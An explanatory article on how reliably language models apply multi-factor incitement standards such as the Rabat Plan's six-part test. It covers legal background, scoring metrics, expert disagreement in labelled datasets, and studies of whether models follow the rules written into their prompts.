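# How reliably language models apply incitement and hate speech standards that have several factors

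## What the standards ask and how a model's verdicts are scored

Incitement to hatred is speech that urges an audience towards discrimination, hostility or violence against a group of people, usually a national, racial or religious one. International law obliges states to ban it. Social media companies also ban it, along with much hateful speech that no law forbids. Judges and human moderators used to decide which statements count. Companies and researchers now also use large language models for this. These are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they can read a post and a written rule and return a verdict. The rules are hard to apply. The best known, from the UN, has six parts, most of which concern facts not found in the text of the post.

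A moderator cannot decide whether to condemn or clear a post that reads only "Time to clean them out of our town" from its words alone. "Them" might refer to a religious minority, the town council a month before an election, or rats. The writer might be the mayor or a fifteen-year-old boy, or a newspaper might have printed the line in order to condemn it. The verdict also depends on whether a crowd burnt down a shop last night, how many people saw the post, and whether any of them live near enough to act on it. Even a moderator who knows all this needs a rule for combining these facts into a yes or a no.

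### The two Covenant articles

The legal basis for these standards is the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), a treaty in force since 1976. Article 19 gives everyone freedom of expression. Article 19(3) allows states to restrict that freedom only by law, and only when necessary to respect other people's rights or reputations or to protect national security, public order, public health or morals. Article 20(2) requires states to outlaw any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to "incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence".

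A ban under Article 20 must also pass the Article 19 test. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the Covenant, confirmed this in its general comment No. 34 (2011). A government that restricts speech must choose the least intrusive means that would work and show "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". The Committee also placed especially high value on open debate about politicians and public institutions, so if "them" refers to the town council, the writer of the post has a strong claim to protection.

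### The six Rabat factors

A judge cannot learn from any of this how to recognise incitement in a particular statement. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) held expert workshops on that problem in 2011 and 2012, and at the last of them, in Rabat, Morocco, the experts adopted the Rabat Plan of Action. OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013) contains the full text, with the six-part threshold test in paragraph 29. The free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 had submitted its own six-part test to the process. Barata (2025) points out in *Legal Approaches to Hate Speech Within the Internet Ecosystem* that the plan is not binding. It is advice to legislators and courts, but it has been influential. Parmar (2018) writes in *Taking Stock of the Impact of the Rabat Plan of Action* that the threshold test has come to define the plan perhaps more than anything else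 in it.

The experts took their definitions from an earlier ARTICLE 19 document, the Camden Principles. "Hatred" and "hostility" both mean intense and irrational emotions of enmity and detestation towards the target group. "Advocacy" requires an intention to promote that hatred publicly. "Incitement" covers statements about national, racial or religious groups that create an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence against their members.

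The first factor is context. The assessor considers the statement in light of the social and political conditions when the speaker made it and others spread it. For the post about the town, the burnt shop is part of the context. The experts added that context may bear directly on intent and causation, so it can also be evidence for those factors.

The next factor is the speaker's position in society, especially their standing with the audience they address. A mayor has more standing than most people, but a fifteen-year-old whom every gang in town follows may have more than the mayor when addressing those gangs.

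Negligence and recklessness are not enough to meet the plan's intent requirement, because Article 20 concerns advocacy and incitement, and merely passing material around is neither. The newspaper that printed the line to condemn it therefore does not meet the requirement, and somebody who shared it without thinking probably doesn't either. The experts described a triangle between the speaker, the target group and the audience, and a statement has to involve all three.

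The content and form factor covers how provocative and direct the speech was, its style, the kind of arguments in it and the balance between them. "Clean them out" states its aim directly but doesn't make clear how it would be done. This is the only factor a reader can judge mostly from the post itself.

Extent covers reach, audience size, frequency, whether the speech was public, and the medium, for which the plan's examples range from a single leaflet to mainstream broadcasting and the Internet. The experts also included whether the audience had the means to act, which arguably belongs under the sixth factor.

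The sixth factor is likelihood, including imminence. Incitement is an inchoate crime, so the offence is complete even if nobody does what the speaker urged. A court must still find a reasonable probability that the speech would have succeeded in producing action against the group, and would have done so fairly directly. The legal charity Media Defence notes in *Must Violence or Hatred Actually Result?* that the probability required varies between different countries' courts.

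### Why "all six" is hard to apply

Paragraph 29 lists the six factors without a rule for combining them, but other UN documents join them with a simple "and". According to the human rights office's *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022), a statement has to fulfil each of the six parts to be a criminal offence. UN guidance for its field presences likewise requires "all of the criteria".

Only intent and likelihood come with anything like a cut-off, and the one for likelihood, "reasonable probability", is loose. The assessor must consider the speaker's standing, but nobody has fixed how much standing is enough to meet the speaker factor. Reach has no fixed threshold either. Nine readers may be too few and ninety thousand plenty, but four hundred readers in a town of three thousand is harder to judge. Two moderators can agree on every fact about that post and still disagree about whether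 four hundred is a large audience. Under a strict "and" rule, which requires all six factors to be met, that disagreement alone changes the verdict, however strong the other five findings are.

Requiring every factor to be met also gives odd results in some cases. An unknown person who tells forty readers to kill their neighbours tonight scores low on standing and reach, so the message might not count as incitement, even though one willing reader is enough for a killing. The alternative is to weigh the factors together, so that a very direct call to violence can make up for a small audience. The wording of paragraph 29 ("may include", "should" consider) fits weighing better than a checklist.

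There is still a good reason for the strict reading. The experts wanted a high threshold because limits on speech must remain the exception, and because they found that states were failing to prosecute real incitement while using vague incitement laws to persecute minorities. A rule that requires all six findings is harder to abuse than one that lets an official weigh the factors against each other, but it protects speakers only if somebody has defined what counts as meeting each part.

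A second gap is that hostility is defined as an emotion, but under the likelihood factor the court looks for action against the group. A post that is likely to make thousands of people detest a minority, but unlikely to make any of them act, could meet the definition of incitement and still fail the likelihood factor. Anyone who tests a language model against the Rabat threshold test has to decide such points beforehand, or the model may lose marks for a defensible reading of the standard. The Council of Europe's *Toolkit for analysing a case of hate speech* is one attempt to turn the plan's general recommendations on each factor into a working method.

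A statement that fails the test can still be harmful. OHCHR reports that the experts wanted states to separate three kinds of expression: speech that is a crime, speech that may justify a civil suit or administrative sanctions, and speech that warrants no sanction but still raises concern about tolerance and civility. A model that can only answer "incitement" or "fine" cannot express the difference between the last two, and it will label some very offensive posts "fine".

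### Other standards leave factors out

American law has a shorter test. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader and held that government may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the speaker directs it at producing imminent lawless action and it is likely to do so. The test covers intent, likelihood and imminence but doesn't require a target group. The speaker's standing and reach matter only so far as they make the action more likely. Because the action must be unlawful, *Brandenburg* would usually protect urging people to shun a minority's shops, while Article 20(2) might treat it as incitement to discrimination.

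The European Union's 2008 Framework Decision, which Parmar identifies as the legal basis for the EU's 2016 code of conduct with online platforms, comes closer to the Covenant. Member states must criminalise intentional public incitement to violence or hatred against a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin, or against a member of such a group. The speaker's standing is not a factor, and extent matters only in that the incitement must be public. The basic offence does not separately require that anyone be likely to act, since stirring up hatred is enough. States may narrow the offence to conduct that is threatening, abusive or insulting, or that is likely to disturb public order. Section 130 of the German Criminal Code has a public-peace element of this kind.

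Platform rules depart furthest from Rabat. Meta's Hateful Conduct policy, in its January 2025 version, bars direct attacks on people over characteristics such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation. It lists the kinds of attack it covers, including dehumanising comparisons and slurs. A post can violate the policy regardless of its likelihood of causing harm, its reach or the speaker's standing. Intent matters mainly for exceptions, such as when a user repeats a slur to condemn it. The policy protects more groups than Article 20(2) does; Parmar criticises the Rabat Plan for omitting sex, sexual orientation, gender identity and disability. Barata traces such policies to company values, business models and pressure from advertisers and governments. Companies are free to remove lawful posts that break their policies.

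Even courts do not always look for every Rabat factor. Barata argues that the European Court of Human Rights has in some judgments moved away from the plan's requirements on intent, causation and likelihood of harm. One of his examples is *Norwood v. The United Kingdom* (2004), about a man whom British courts had convicted for displaying a poster of the burning Twin Towers with the words "Islam out of Britain". The Court rejected his complaint because it saw the poster as a general attack on all Muslims in the country, incompatible with tolerance and social peace. A model that cleared the poster because it found no imminent harm would be applying Rabat defensibly but would disagree with the Court. Whether that counts as an error depends on which standard the tester has chosen.

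### From the policy to a label

An operator can use a language model as a moderator without any new training. The operator writes a prompt, the text the model receives, which contains the policy, the post, any available background and an instruction about the form of the answer. The model might reply with the single word "violation", a rating from 1 to 5, or a label with a paragraph of reasons. Ordinary software then picks out the label and removes the post, leaves it up or sends it to a person. With ratings, the operator also has to choose the number at which a post is flagged. A lower number catches more violations but also flags more permitted posts.

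The model has only the prompt and its general knowledge from training. Given only the line about the town, it can assess content and form and guess at intent, but it has no facts about the writer's standing, the size of the audience or last night's fire. It may well return a confident label anyway. A test that gives a model only the posts therefore measures how well it judges wording and cannot establish whether it applies all six Rabat factors, even when the prompt includes all of paragraph 29.

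### Accuracy, precision, recall and kappa

A tester scores the model's labels by comparing them with reference labels from human experts or an institution such as a court. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 posts in a test set are violations according to the reference labels. The model flags 200 posts, including 90 of the 100 violations.

| | Reference: violation | Reference: permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
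| Model flags | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Model does not flag | 10 | 790 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all posts on which the model's verdict matches the reference, here 90 plus 790 out of 1,000, or 88%. Recall is the share of violations that the model flags, 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are violations, 90 out of 200, or 45%. More than half of the posts this model would remove break no rule, which is what over-flagging means. Researchers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.60 here.

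When violations are rare, accuracy depends mostly on leaving permitted posts unflagged. A program that never flags anything would agree with the reference on all 900 permitted posts, so its accuracy would be 90%, two points higher than the model's, even though it would miss every violation.

Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater flagged posts at random but at their own actual rate. The model flags 20% of posts and the reference flags 10%. By chance, both would flag 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 of the posts and both would pass 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, so pₑ is 0.74. With an observed agreement of 0.88, κ = (0.88 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the program that flags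 nothing, pₑ is 0.90, the same as its accuracy, so kappa is 0.

Kappa does not show the direction of the errors, however. If the two raters are swapped, so that the reference finds 200 violations and the model flags 100 posts, 90 of them correctly, accuracy and kappa stay at 88% and 0.54. But precision is now 90% and recall 45%, so the model misses more than half of the violations instead of removing too much. Telling these mistakes apart requires precision and recall as well.

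Precision and kappa also depend on the base rate, the share of all posts that truly violate the standard. The model in the table catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags about 12% of permitted posts. At these rates, its precision is 88% and its kappa 0.78 on a test set in which half the posts are violations. On a feed where 1% of posts are violations, it would catch 9 of the 10 violations in every thousand posts and wrongly flag 121 permitted posts, for a precision of 7% and a kappa of 0.11. Its accuracy would be about 88% in both cases.

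## Setting the reference answers when experts disagree

Accuracy, precision, recall and kappa are all calculated as if the reference labels were correct. If one label in ten is wrong, a model that judges every post correctly gets 90% accuracy, while a model that repeats all the labellers' mistakes gets 100%. With a multi-factor standard, the tester often can't tell which labels are wrong, because qualified people reach opposite verdicts on the same post under the same law.

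### Three experts and three national laws

Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Speech According to the Law*, measured how often this happens. They gave 100 English tweets that crowd workers had already labelled as hateful towards immigrants or women to a doctoral candidate in criminal law, a master's student in criminology and a holder of a master's degree in European law. Each expert marked every tweet as prosecutable or not under the hate speech laws of Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom. The work took about ten hours, including three spent reading and summarising the laws. The experts also looked up further legislation because they felt they could not judge responsibly from the supplied texts alone.

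| | Greece | Italy | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa, experts A and B | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Kappa, experts B and C | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Kappa, experts A and C | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Average kappa | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Tweets all three called prosecutable | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Tweets two called prosecutable | 16 | 16 | 11 |
| Tweets one called prosecutable | 32 | 17 | 22 |
| Tweets none called prosecutable | 48 | 58 | 59 |

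The experts disagreed on 48 of the 100 tweets under Greek law and on 33 under each of the other two laws. They would probably have agreed more often if the sample had included plainly harmless tweets, but it was limited to tweets that needed a legal standard to decide. Agreement may have been lowest under Greek law because the statute requires that the incitement endanger public order and expose its targets to danger, which is hard to establish from a tweet alone.

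One of the tweets read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two experts thought that a call for deportation did not necessarily reflect a racial motive. The third called the tweet prosecutable after considering its timing, the political climate and the hashtag's reference to the wall on the US–Mexico border. Korre and colleagues do not think either side is necessarily wrong. Nobody had told the experts whether they could use political context.

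The Rabat threshold test requires experts to consider the background to a statement, since context is its first factor. A platform rule about wording might forbid this. The tester has to decide whether the experts may use background before they start, and then give the model the same background they have. Otherwise a disagreement between the model and the experts may only reflect different instructions.

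### What the models scored against these labels

Korre and colleagues gave the same tweets to two language models, Alibaba's Qwen2 (7 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3 (70 billion). Both date from 2024 and are much weaker than today's leading models. Each model had to rate each tweet from 0 ("not prosecutable") to 3 ("surely prosecutable"). The reference label was the number of experts who had called the tweet prosecutable. The score was the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the model's rating and the reference label.

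When the prompt contained no example tweets, Qwen2's error ranged from 1.07 to 1.51 and Llama 3's from 1.42 to 1.94. Both models did worse than a program that always answered 0. Based on the vote counts in the table, that program's error would have been 0.76 for Greece and Italy and 0.68 for the UK.

Adding the text of the law made little difference. Across 30 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the prompt included the statute, the error fell in 16 pairs, rose in 13 and stayed the same in one, and the average drop was under 0.03. Korre and colleagues conclude that the models often failed to use the law in the prompt and relied on what they had learned in training. Examples helped Qwen2 much more. With the other 99 labelled tweets in the prompt and no statute, its error was between 0.67 and 0.71. But the 99 examples also show that these experts mostly answer no, so the improvement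 may not reflect a better understanding of the law.

Some of the error comes from the labels. The experts answered yes or no, while the models had to estimate a likelihood. An answer of "unlikely prosecutable" for a tweet that all three experts judged not prosecutable arguably matches their judgment, but it counts as an error of 1. The experts had also read legislation that the prompts left out.

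A tester who is short of experts could let a model write the reference labels, but those labels may be less reliable. Korre and colleagues tried something close to this. They had Qwen2 label 1,000 more tweets, filtered out some that looked wrong and used the rest to train four smaller classifiers. These classifiers had errors between 0.79 and 2.13, compared with 0.44 to 0.61 when they were trained on expert labels.

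### A fixed rule or a personal view

Labellers disagree less once they know what kind of answer the tester wants. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish "prescriptive" labelling, in which labellers apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it, from "descriptive" labelling, in which they give their own opinions, as in a survey.

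Their experiment split 60 people into three groups of 20, and each group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second received detailed guidelines and answered whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition. The agreement figures here are Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

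| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People who had only the short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their own opinion, and they disagreed about much the same posts. Röttger and colleagues infer that the people with the definition fell back on their personal views. Paragraph 29 of the Rabat Plan is longer than a short definition, but it leaves most of its thresholds open, so experts who receive only that paragraph may well fall back on their personal views too.

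A test of whether a model applies a standard correctly needs rule-based labels. Opinion-based labels suit other tests, such as whether a platform's users would accept the model's verdicts. When labellers giving their own opinions disagree, it is hard to tell whether they hold different beliefs or one of them misread the post. When labellers following a fixed rule disagree, either somebody misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap, and the tester can find out which and fix it. The disagreement over #BuildThatWall exposed a gap. Röttger and colleagues concede that some gaps will always remain, since even long legal definitions leave room for interpretation.

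A kappa of 0.78 does not show that the guidelines were right, though, because twenty people can consistently apply a bad reading of the law. Someone who knows the standard has to check the guidelines, and preferably a sample of the verdicts too.

### Splitting the rule into smaller questions

Because lawyers are expensive, Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2022) tested in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* whether laypeople could produce legal labels by answering simple questions. They turned the EU's Framework Decision into a decision tree. The annotator first decides whether the post concerns a group of people, or a person as a member of one, then whether a characteristic listed in the Decision, such as race or religion, defines that group, and finally whether the post incites hatred or violence against it. Annotators never give an overall verdict. Instead, a post counts as punishable only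 if their answers identify both a protected target and inciting conduct.

An earlier feasibility study used 156 German posts, which were invented because German prosecutors must open an investigation into any real post they find punishable. Prosecutors from a cybercrime centre judged the posts under section 130 of the Criminal Code using their own expertise, without a tree, and agreed closely with one another. Laypeople who had only the text of section 130 agreed very little. Those who answered the separate questions agreed more, both among themselves and with the prosecutors.

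For the full data set, two paid laypeople used a manual to label 1,000 German posts under the EU rule. A qualified lawyer labelled 101 of those posts in the same way.

| | Laypeople 1 and 2 | Layperson 1 and lawyer | Layperson 2 and lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any protected target | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Inciting violence | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Inciting hatred | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Any inciting conduct | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
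| Punishable | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Agreement is moderate on target and conduct and lower on the verdict that the tree derives from them. Zufall and colleagues take this to mean that people agree on the facts but disagree on the interpretation. The near-chance agreement on inciting hatred supports this reading, because identifying it requires much more interpretation than identifying a call to burn something down.

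The tree's structure and the rarity of punishable posts probably also lower kappa. The tree requires both the target and the conduct to qualify, so people who disagree on either one can reach different verdicts. If two people each call 5 posts in 100 punishable and have 2 of those in common, they give the same verdict on 94 posts, but their kappa is only 0.37. At the data set's overall rate, the lawyer's 101 posts would contain about four punishable ones, so changing one verdict could shift these kappas considerably.

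The choice of law matters too. *Operationalizing the legal concept of 'Incitement to Hatred' as an NLP task* (Zufall, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the project, drew 1,000 posts from the same sources but had annotators judge them under section 130. The kappas for the punishable label were 0.58 to 0.66. Section 130 also protects "sections of the population" such as refugees, whereas the EU rule doesn't cover attacks on "foreigners" or "refugees" in general. Foreigners and migrants were the most frequent target in the posts, so annotators who applied the EU rule repeatedly had to deal with that boundary.

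Like the EU rule itself, the decision tree leaves out three Rabat factors, namely the speaker's standing, the size of the audience and the likelihood of harm. Laypeople who can apply the tree might do much worse on those factors.

### The German data set

Later studies have reused these posts to test language models, so readers of those studies should know where the posts came from. For example, *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (Von Cossel, 2026) calls the posts the Legal Hate Speech Dataset and scores models against both lay and expert labels.

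| Source | Posts | Punishable under the EU rule |
|---|---|---|
| Written by nine volunteers | 157 | 13.5% |
| Web search for posts in court decisions | 80 | 6.2% |
| Reports to an anti-hate initiative | 88 | 10.2% |
| Tweets from an earlier set, abusive or insulting | 425 | 0.9% |
| Tweets from the same set, not offensive | 250 | 0.0% |

These percentages come to about 39 punishable posts, or 4% of the total, and volunteers invented more than half of them. Only about four of the 425 abusive or insulting tweets were punishable, so a model that flagged all abuse would wrongly flag almost all of them. A legal expert settled the label when the two laypeople disagreed, but a mistake they both made could go uncorrected. To comply with data protection law, Zufall and colleagues released only the invented posts. Anyone who tests a model on the public data is therefore using posts written to sound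 like incitement, which may be easier for a model to classify than real ones.

Other collections with legal labels are also small. *A Novel Dataset for Classifying German Hate Speech Comments with Criminal Relevance* (Kums, Meyer and colleagues) provides 351 comments to be classified by section of the German Criminal Code.

### One label, a graded label or all of them

The tester has to turn the experts' votes into reference answers that a program can use to score a model. Suppose a model flags exactly the 20 tweets that at least two of the three experts found prosecutable under Greek law. Its score depends entirely on how the tester counts the votes.

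| A tweet is a violation if | Violations | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three experts say so | 4 | 20% | 100% |
| at least two say so | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| at least one says so | 52 | 100% | 38% |

The majority label is the usual choice. It gives one answer per post, which precision and recall require. It also resembles how a panel of judges decides and cancels out occasional slips by one labeller. But it treats a 2–1 split the same as a unanimous verdict. For a criminal standard, there is a case for requiring unanimity, since courts resolve doubt in favour of the accused, though that leaves only four Greek violations, and each one the model misses would lower its recall by 25 points.

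A graded label, such as the 0-to-3 vote count that Korre and colleagues used, records how the experts split and penalises a near miss less than a complete reversal. But it treats the share of votes as a degree of illegality. If one expert considered political context and judged a tweet prosecutable, while two ignored it and judged the tweet permitted, the tweet's legality depends on which reading of the law is applied, and a score of 1 out of 3 doesn't show that. A graded label suits posts where the experts read the rule the same way but disagree about how strong the evidence is.

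The tester can also keep every expert's label. This requires nothing extra, and the tester can still work out a majority or graded label later. Only this option preserves who disagreed with whom. But it doesn't produce a single score, and three experts are too few to represent a whole profession's opinion. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing opinion on each post takes dozens of labellers, if not hundreds.

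For a multi-factor standard, each expert's finding on each factor is also worth keeping. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guideline led them to a label, so nobody can reconstruct it afterwards. Experts' findings can differ even when their verdicts agree. The 2020 paper on section 130 treats Germans as outside the protected groups because they are the majority. Von Cossel counts them as protected, but clears a post calling for them to be wiped out because he thinks an attack on the majority can't disturb the public peace in the required sense. Both readings lead to "not punishable", but a model that counts Germans as a protected group would be right under von Cossel's reading and wrong under the paper's.

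### Comparing the model with each expert

A kappa of 0.40 between a model and the reference labels is low, but the experts themselves reach only 0.43. To account for this, evaluators can calculate the model's kappa with each expert separately and compare these figures with the experts' kappas with one another, which were 0.39, 0.61 and 0.30 under UK law. A model whose kappas with the three experts were 0.35, 0.45 and 0.40 would agree with them about as well as they agree with one another, but one that scored 0.10 with each would not. Korre and colleagues scored their models only against the experts' combined vote, so the models' error figures can't be compared directly with the experts' kappas.

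Comparing the model's agreement with the majority label to the agreement between two experts would be unfair to the experts. A majority vote reduces the effect of individual quirks, so a rater will usually agree with it more than with any other single rater.

A model can exceed the agreement between experts, which Zufall and colleagues describe as an upper bound for the task. If its prompt or training data contains many of one expert's labels, it can learn that expert's habits and agree with him more than his colleagues do. That would be imitation, so the test should use an expert whose labels are in neither the prompt nor the training data.

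Low agreement among experts also sets a standard that a model can easily meet. The average kappa under Greek law was 0.19, and matching it would have shown very little about a model, because the experts themselves did not agree on what the law requires of a tweet. When agreement is this low, the tester should go back to the guidelines and have the experts label again before testing any model. Using more experts also helps, because the result then depends less on who is chosen. With only two of the three experts, the measured agreement under UK law would have been between 0.30 and 0.61, depending on which two were used.

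## Writing the standard into the prompt and checking that the model follows it

Even with sound reference labels, a high score doesn't show that a model followed the standard in its prompt. Language models pick up a general sense of what is offensive during training, and on most posts it leads to the same verdict as a written standard. Korre and colleagues saw a sign that models may ignore the standard when adding the text of a law to the prompt barely reduced their models' errors.

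A tester can check which rule a model is using by giving it the same post under different rules and seeing whether the verdict changes when it should. For example, *Brandenburg* usually protects a call to boycott a minority's shops, but Article 20(2) might not, so a model that flags such a post under both standards is not applying *Brandenburg*.

The tester needs a reference label for each post under each rule. The test set also has to include posts on which the rules agree, or a model that changed its verdict every time the prompt changed would get full marks. (If the tester only rewords a rule and keeps its meaning, no verdict should change, but that is a test of consistency.)

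### Right under each rule but not under both

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, use a toy example to show why accuracy under each rule is not enough. A model judges three posts under two rules and gives the same verdict under both. With imaginary posts, one rule against abusive wording and another against encouraging harm, it works like this:

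| Post | Wording rule | Harm rule | Model, under both rules | Right under both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of slurs ending in a call to attack a family | violation | violation | violation | yes |
| A news report that quotes the slurs at length | violation | permitted | violation | no |
| A polite suggestion that neighbours drive the family out | permitted | violation | violation | no |

The model judges two out of three posts correctly under the wording rule, and the same proportion under the harm rule. It judges only one in three correctly under both rules, because it gives each post the same verdict whichever rule applies.

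### How the DECO study worked

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on a large scale with a method they call Diagnostic Evaluation of Content, or DECO. They used three rules, based mainly on OpenAI's moderation guidelines. The appearance rule bans posts in which harmful or sensitive expressions are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant. The intention rule bans posts whose author personally expresses, endorses or encourages harmful behaviour. The demonstration rule bans posts that give practical instructions or details a reader could copy.

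These rules are alternatives rather than parts of one standard, and they apply to drugs, self-harm and sexual content as well as hate. None of them covers the speaker's standing, the size of the audience or the likelihood of harm. The study is therefore mostly relevant to two Rabat factors: intent, and content and form.

The posts came from four existing data sets, including 20,000 online comments from Civil Comments and 5,000 messages from ToxicChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The existing labels combined several kinds of harm, so Zhang and colleagues had to produce a label for each rule. They had GPT-4.1, which was not one of the models under test, score every post from 0 to 10 on six factors without seeing the rules:

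- f1: how much harmful or sensitive wording the post contains
- f2: how far it deals with harmful themes
- f3: how strongly the author supports or encourages what the post describes
- f4: how far it sets out steps or methods
- f5: how vivid and concrete its details are
- f6: how far the author criticises, rejects or neutrally reports what the post describes

Fixed formulas then turned the scores into labels.

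| Rule | The post is a violation if |
|---|---|
| Appearance | f1 > 2 |
| Intention | f2 > 3, f3 > 3 and f3 − f6 > 2 |
| Demonstration | f2 > 3, and either f4 > 4 or f5 > 4 |

The intention formula subtracts the distance score from the support score, which keeps it from flagging people who only report or criticise something harmful. One commenter wrote that Somali refugees in Canada had failed economically and that many were violent criminals, and asked why the country would want more of them. GPT-4.1 gave the comment 8 for harmful themes, 4 for support and 0 for distance. The comment violates the intention rule because the scores for harmful themes and support are both above 3, and support minus distance (4 − 0) is above 2.

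Four models then judged the posts under one rule at a time, without seeing the scores: Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (70 billion), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.2 got these results on Civil Comments:

| Labels | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original combined labels | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Appearance | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Intention | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Demonstration | 0.98 | 0.75 |

Under the intention rule, GPT-5.2 missed two-thirds of the violations but was still 91% accurate, because few comments broke the rule. These figures imply that at most about 13% did, so a program that cleared every comment would have been at least about 87% accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 92% accurate and caught 25% of the violations. Under the appearance rule, the models mostly made the opposite error and flagged posts that didn't break the rule, such as those with only mild or casual swearing.

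### What pair accuracy adds

Pair accuracy takes two rules at a time and counts a post as correct only if the model's verdict is right under both. Zhang and colleagues report it separately for posts on which the two rules require the same verdict and posts on which they require different ones. On the posts that require different verdicts, a model that ignored the rule would score 0, and one that guessed at random would score 0.25. These are GPT-5.2's scores:

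| Rules compared | Civil Comments, same verdict | Civil Comments, different verdicts | ToxicChat, same verdict | ToxicChat, different verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance and intention | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Intention and demonstration | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Appearance and demonstration | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

A model can score low even if it takes the change of rule into account. Most of the Civil Comments posts that the intention and demonstration rules classify differently break only the intention rule. GPT-5.2 cleared about two-thirds of the posts that break the intention rule, so its score of 0.29 largely reflects its recall of 0.33. It may distinguish the two rules well enough but require stronger evidence of bad intent than the formula does.

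That explanation fits ToxicChat less well, where GPT-5.2 found 73% of the intention violations but scored only 0.17 on this pair of rules. Llama scored 0.06. In one example, a user asks how to kill a person and get away with it. The message shows harmful intent but contains no instructions, and merely requesting them is explicitly safe under the prompt for the demonstration rule. Llama flagged the message under both rules. To distinguish these kinds of failure, a tester should also report how often the verdict changed and in which direction.

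### Whether the DECO labels are good enough

A language model and a formula produced the reference labels, so some verdicts counted as errors may be correct. Zhang and colleagues accept that the labels are not ground truth, and they compared them with human labels. Five annotators with research backgrounds in language processing labelled 200 posts under each rule, without seeing the scores or the models' verdicts. The sample deliberately included many posts on which the rules require different verdicts.

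| Agreement | Appearance | Intention | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two annotators, on average | 70% | 71% | 83% |
| Between an annotator and the DECO label, on average | 77% | 80% | 92% |
| Between the annotators' majority and the DECO label | 82% | 84% | 98% |

This is decent support for the labels, especially for the demonstration rule. But it doesn't mean that annotators agree with DECO more than with each other, because Zhang and colleagues treated "uncertain" answers differently in the two comparisons. They counted a disagreement when only one of two annotators answered "uncertain", but left uncertain answers out when they compared annotators with DECO.

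The intention labels need more caution. The annotators had detailed guidelines with examples, while the models had only a two-sentence rule. The guidelines cover an author who desires or justifies harm, but the models' rule mentions only an author who expresses, endorses, encourages or presses others towards "sensitive behaviours". A model that took its prompt literally could reasonably clear the comment about Somali refugees, since opposing immigration is not obviously a sensitive behaviour. At least one model did clear it, and the study counts this as a miss.

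The label for the comment about Somali refugees also depends on the threshold. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter thresholds, which require f3 to exceed 5, and found the same general pattern of results. But that comment scores 4 on f3, so it would no longer be a violation. Neither would two other comments they print as examples of missed intention, which score 4 and 5.

If a third of the supposed violations were really permitted, and GPT-5.2 had cleared all of those, its true recall would be about 0.5 instead of 0.33, which is still low. So these models probably do miss a lot of hostile intent on Civil Comments, but the exact recall figure may be wrong.

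### Moving a model away from its default verdicts

In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) measured how much adding a written policy to the prompt changes a model's verdicts. They used two small models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), and 500 tweets from an older data set, of which 150 were hateful, 200 were offensive but not hateful, and 150 were neither. Each model first decided, with no policy in the prompt, whether to remove or allow each tweet. It then judged the tweets again under a permissive policy, which removes only explicit dehumanisation based on protected characteristics, and under a restrictive one, which removes slurs and anything that might offend, regardless of intent.

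Barreto and colleagues assessed the permissive policy on the tweets the model had originally removed, and the restrictive policy on those it had originally allowed. They define the override success rate as the share of these verdicts that changed, and they treat the unchanged verdicts as "inertia" from the model's earlier training.

This overstates the inertia, because many of the verdicts should not have changed. According to the study's own answer key, both policies remove hateful tweets and both allow tweets that are neither hateful nor offensive. A model that originally removed a hateful tweet should therefore go on removing it under the permissive policy. The subgroup figures make it possible to count only the tweets that needed a new verdict:

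| Model and policy | Override success rate as reported | Changed, among tweets that needed a new verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, permissive | 50.9% of 373 | 156 of 227 (69%) |
| Llama, restrictive | 48.0% of 127 | 24 of 28 (86%) |
| Mistral, permissive | 73.4% of 414 | 222 of 265 (84%) |
| Mistral, restrictive | 58.1% of 86 | 13 of 14 (93%) |

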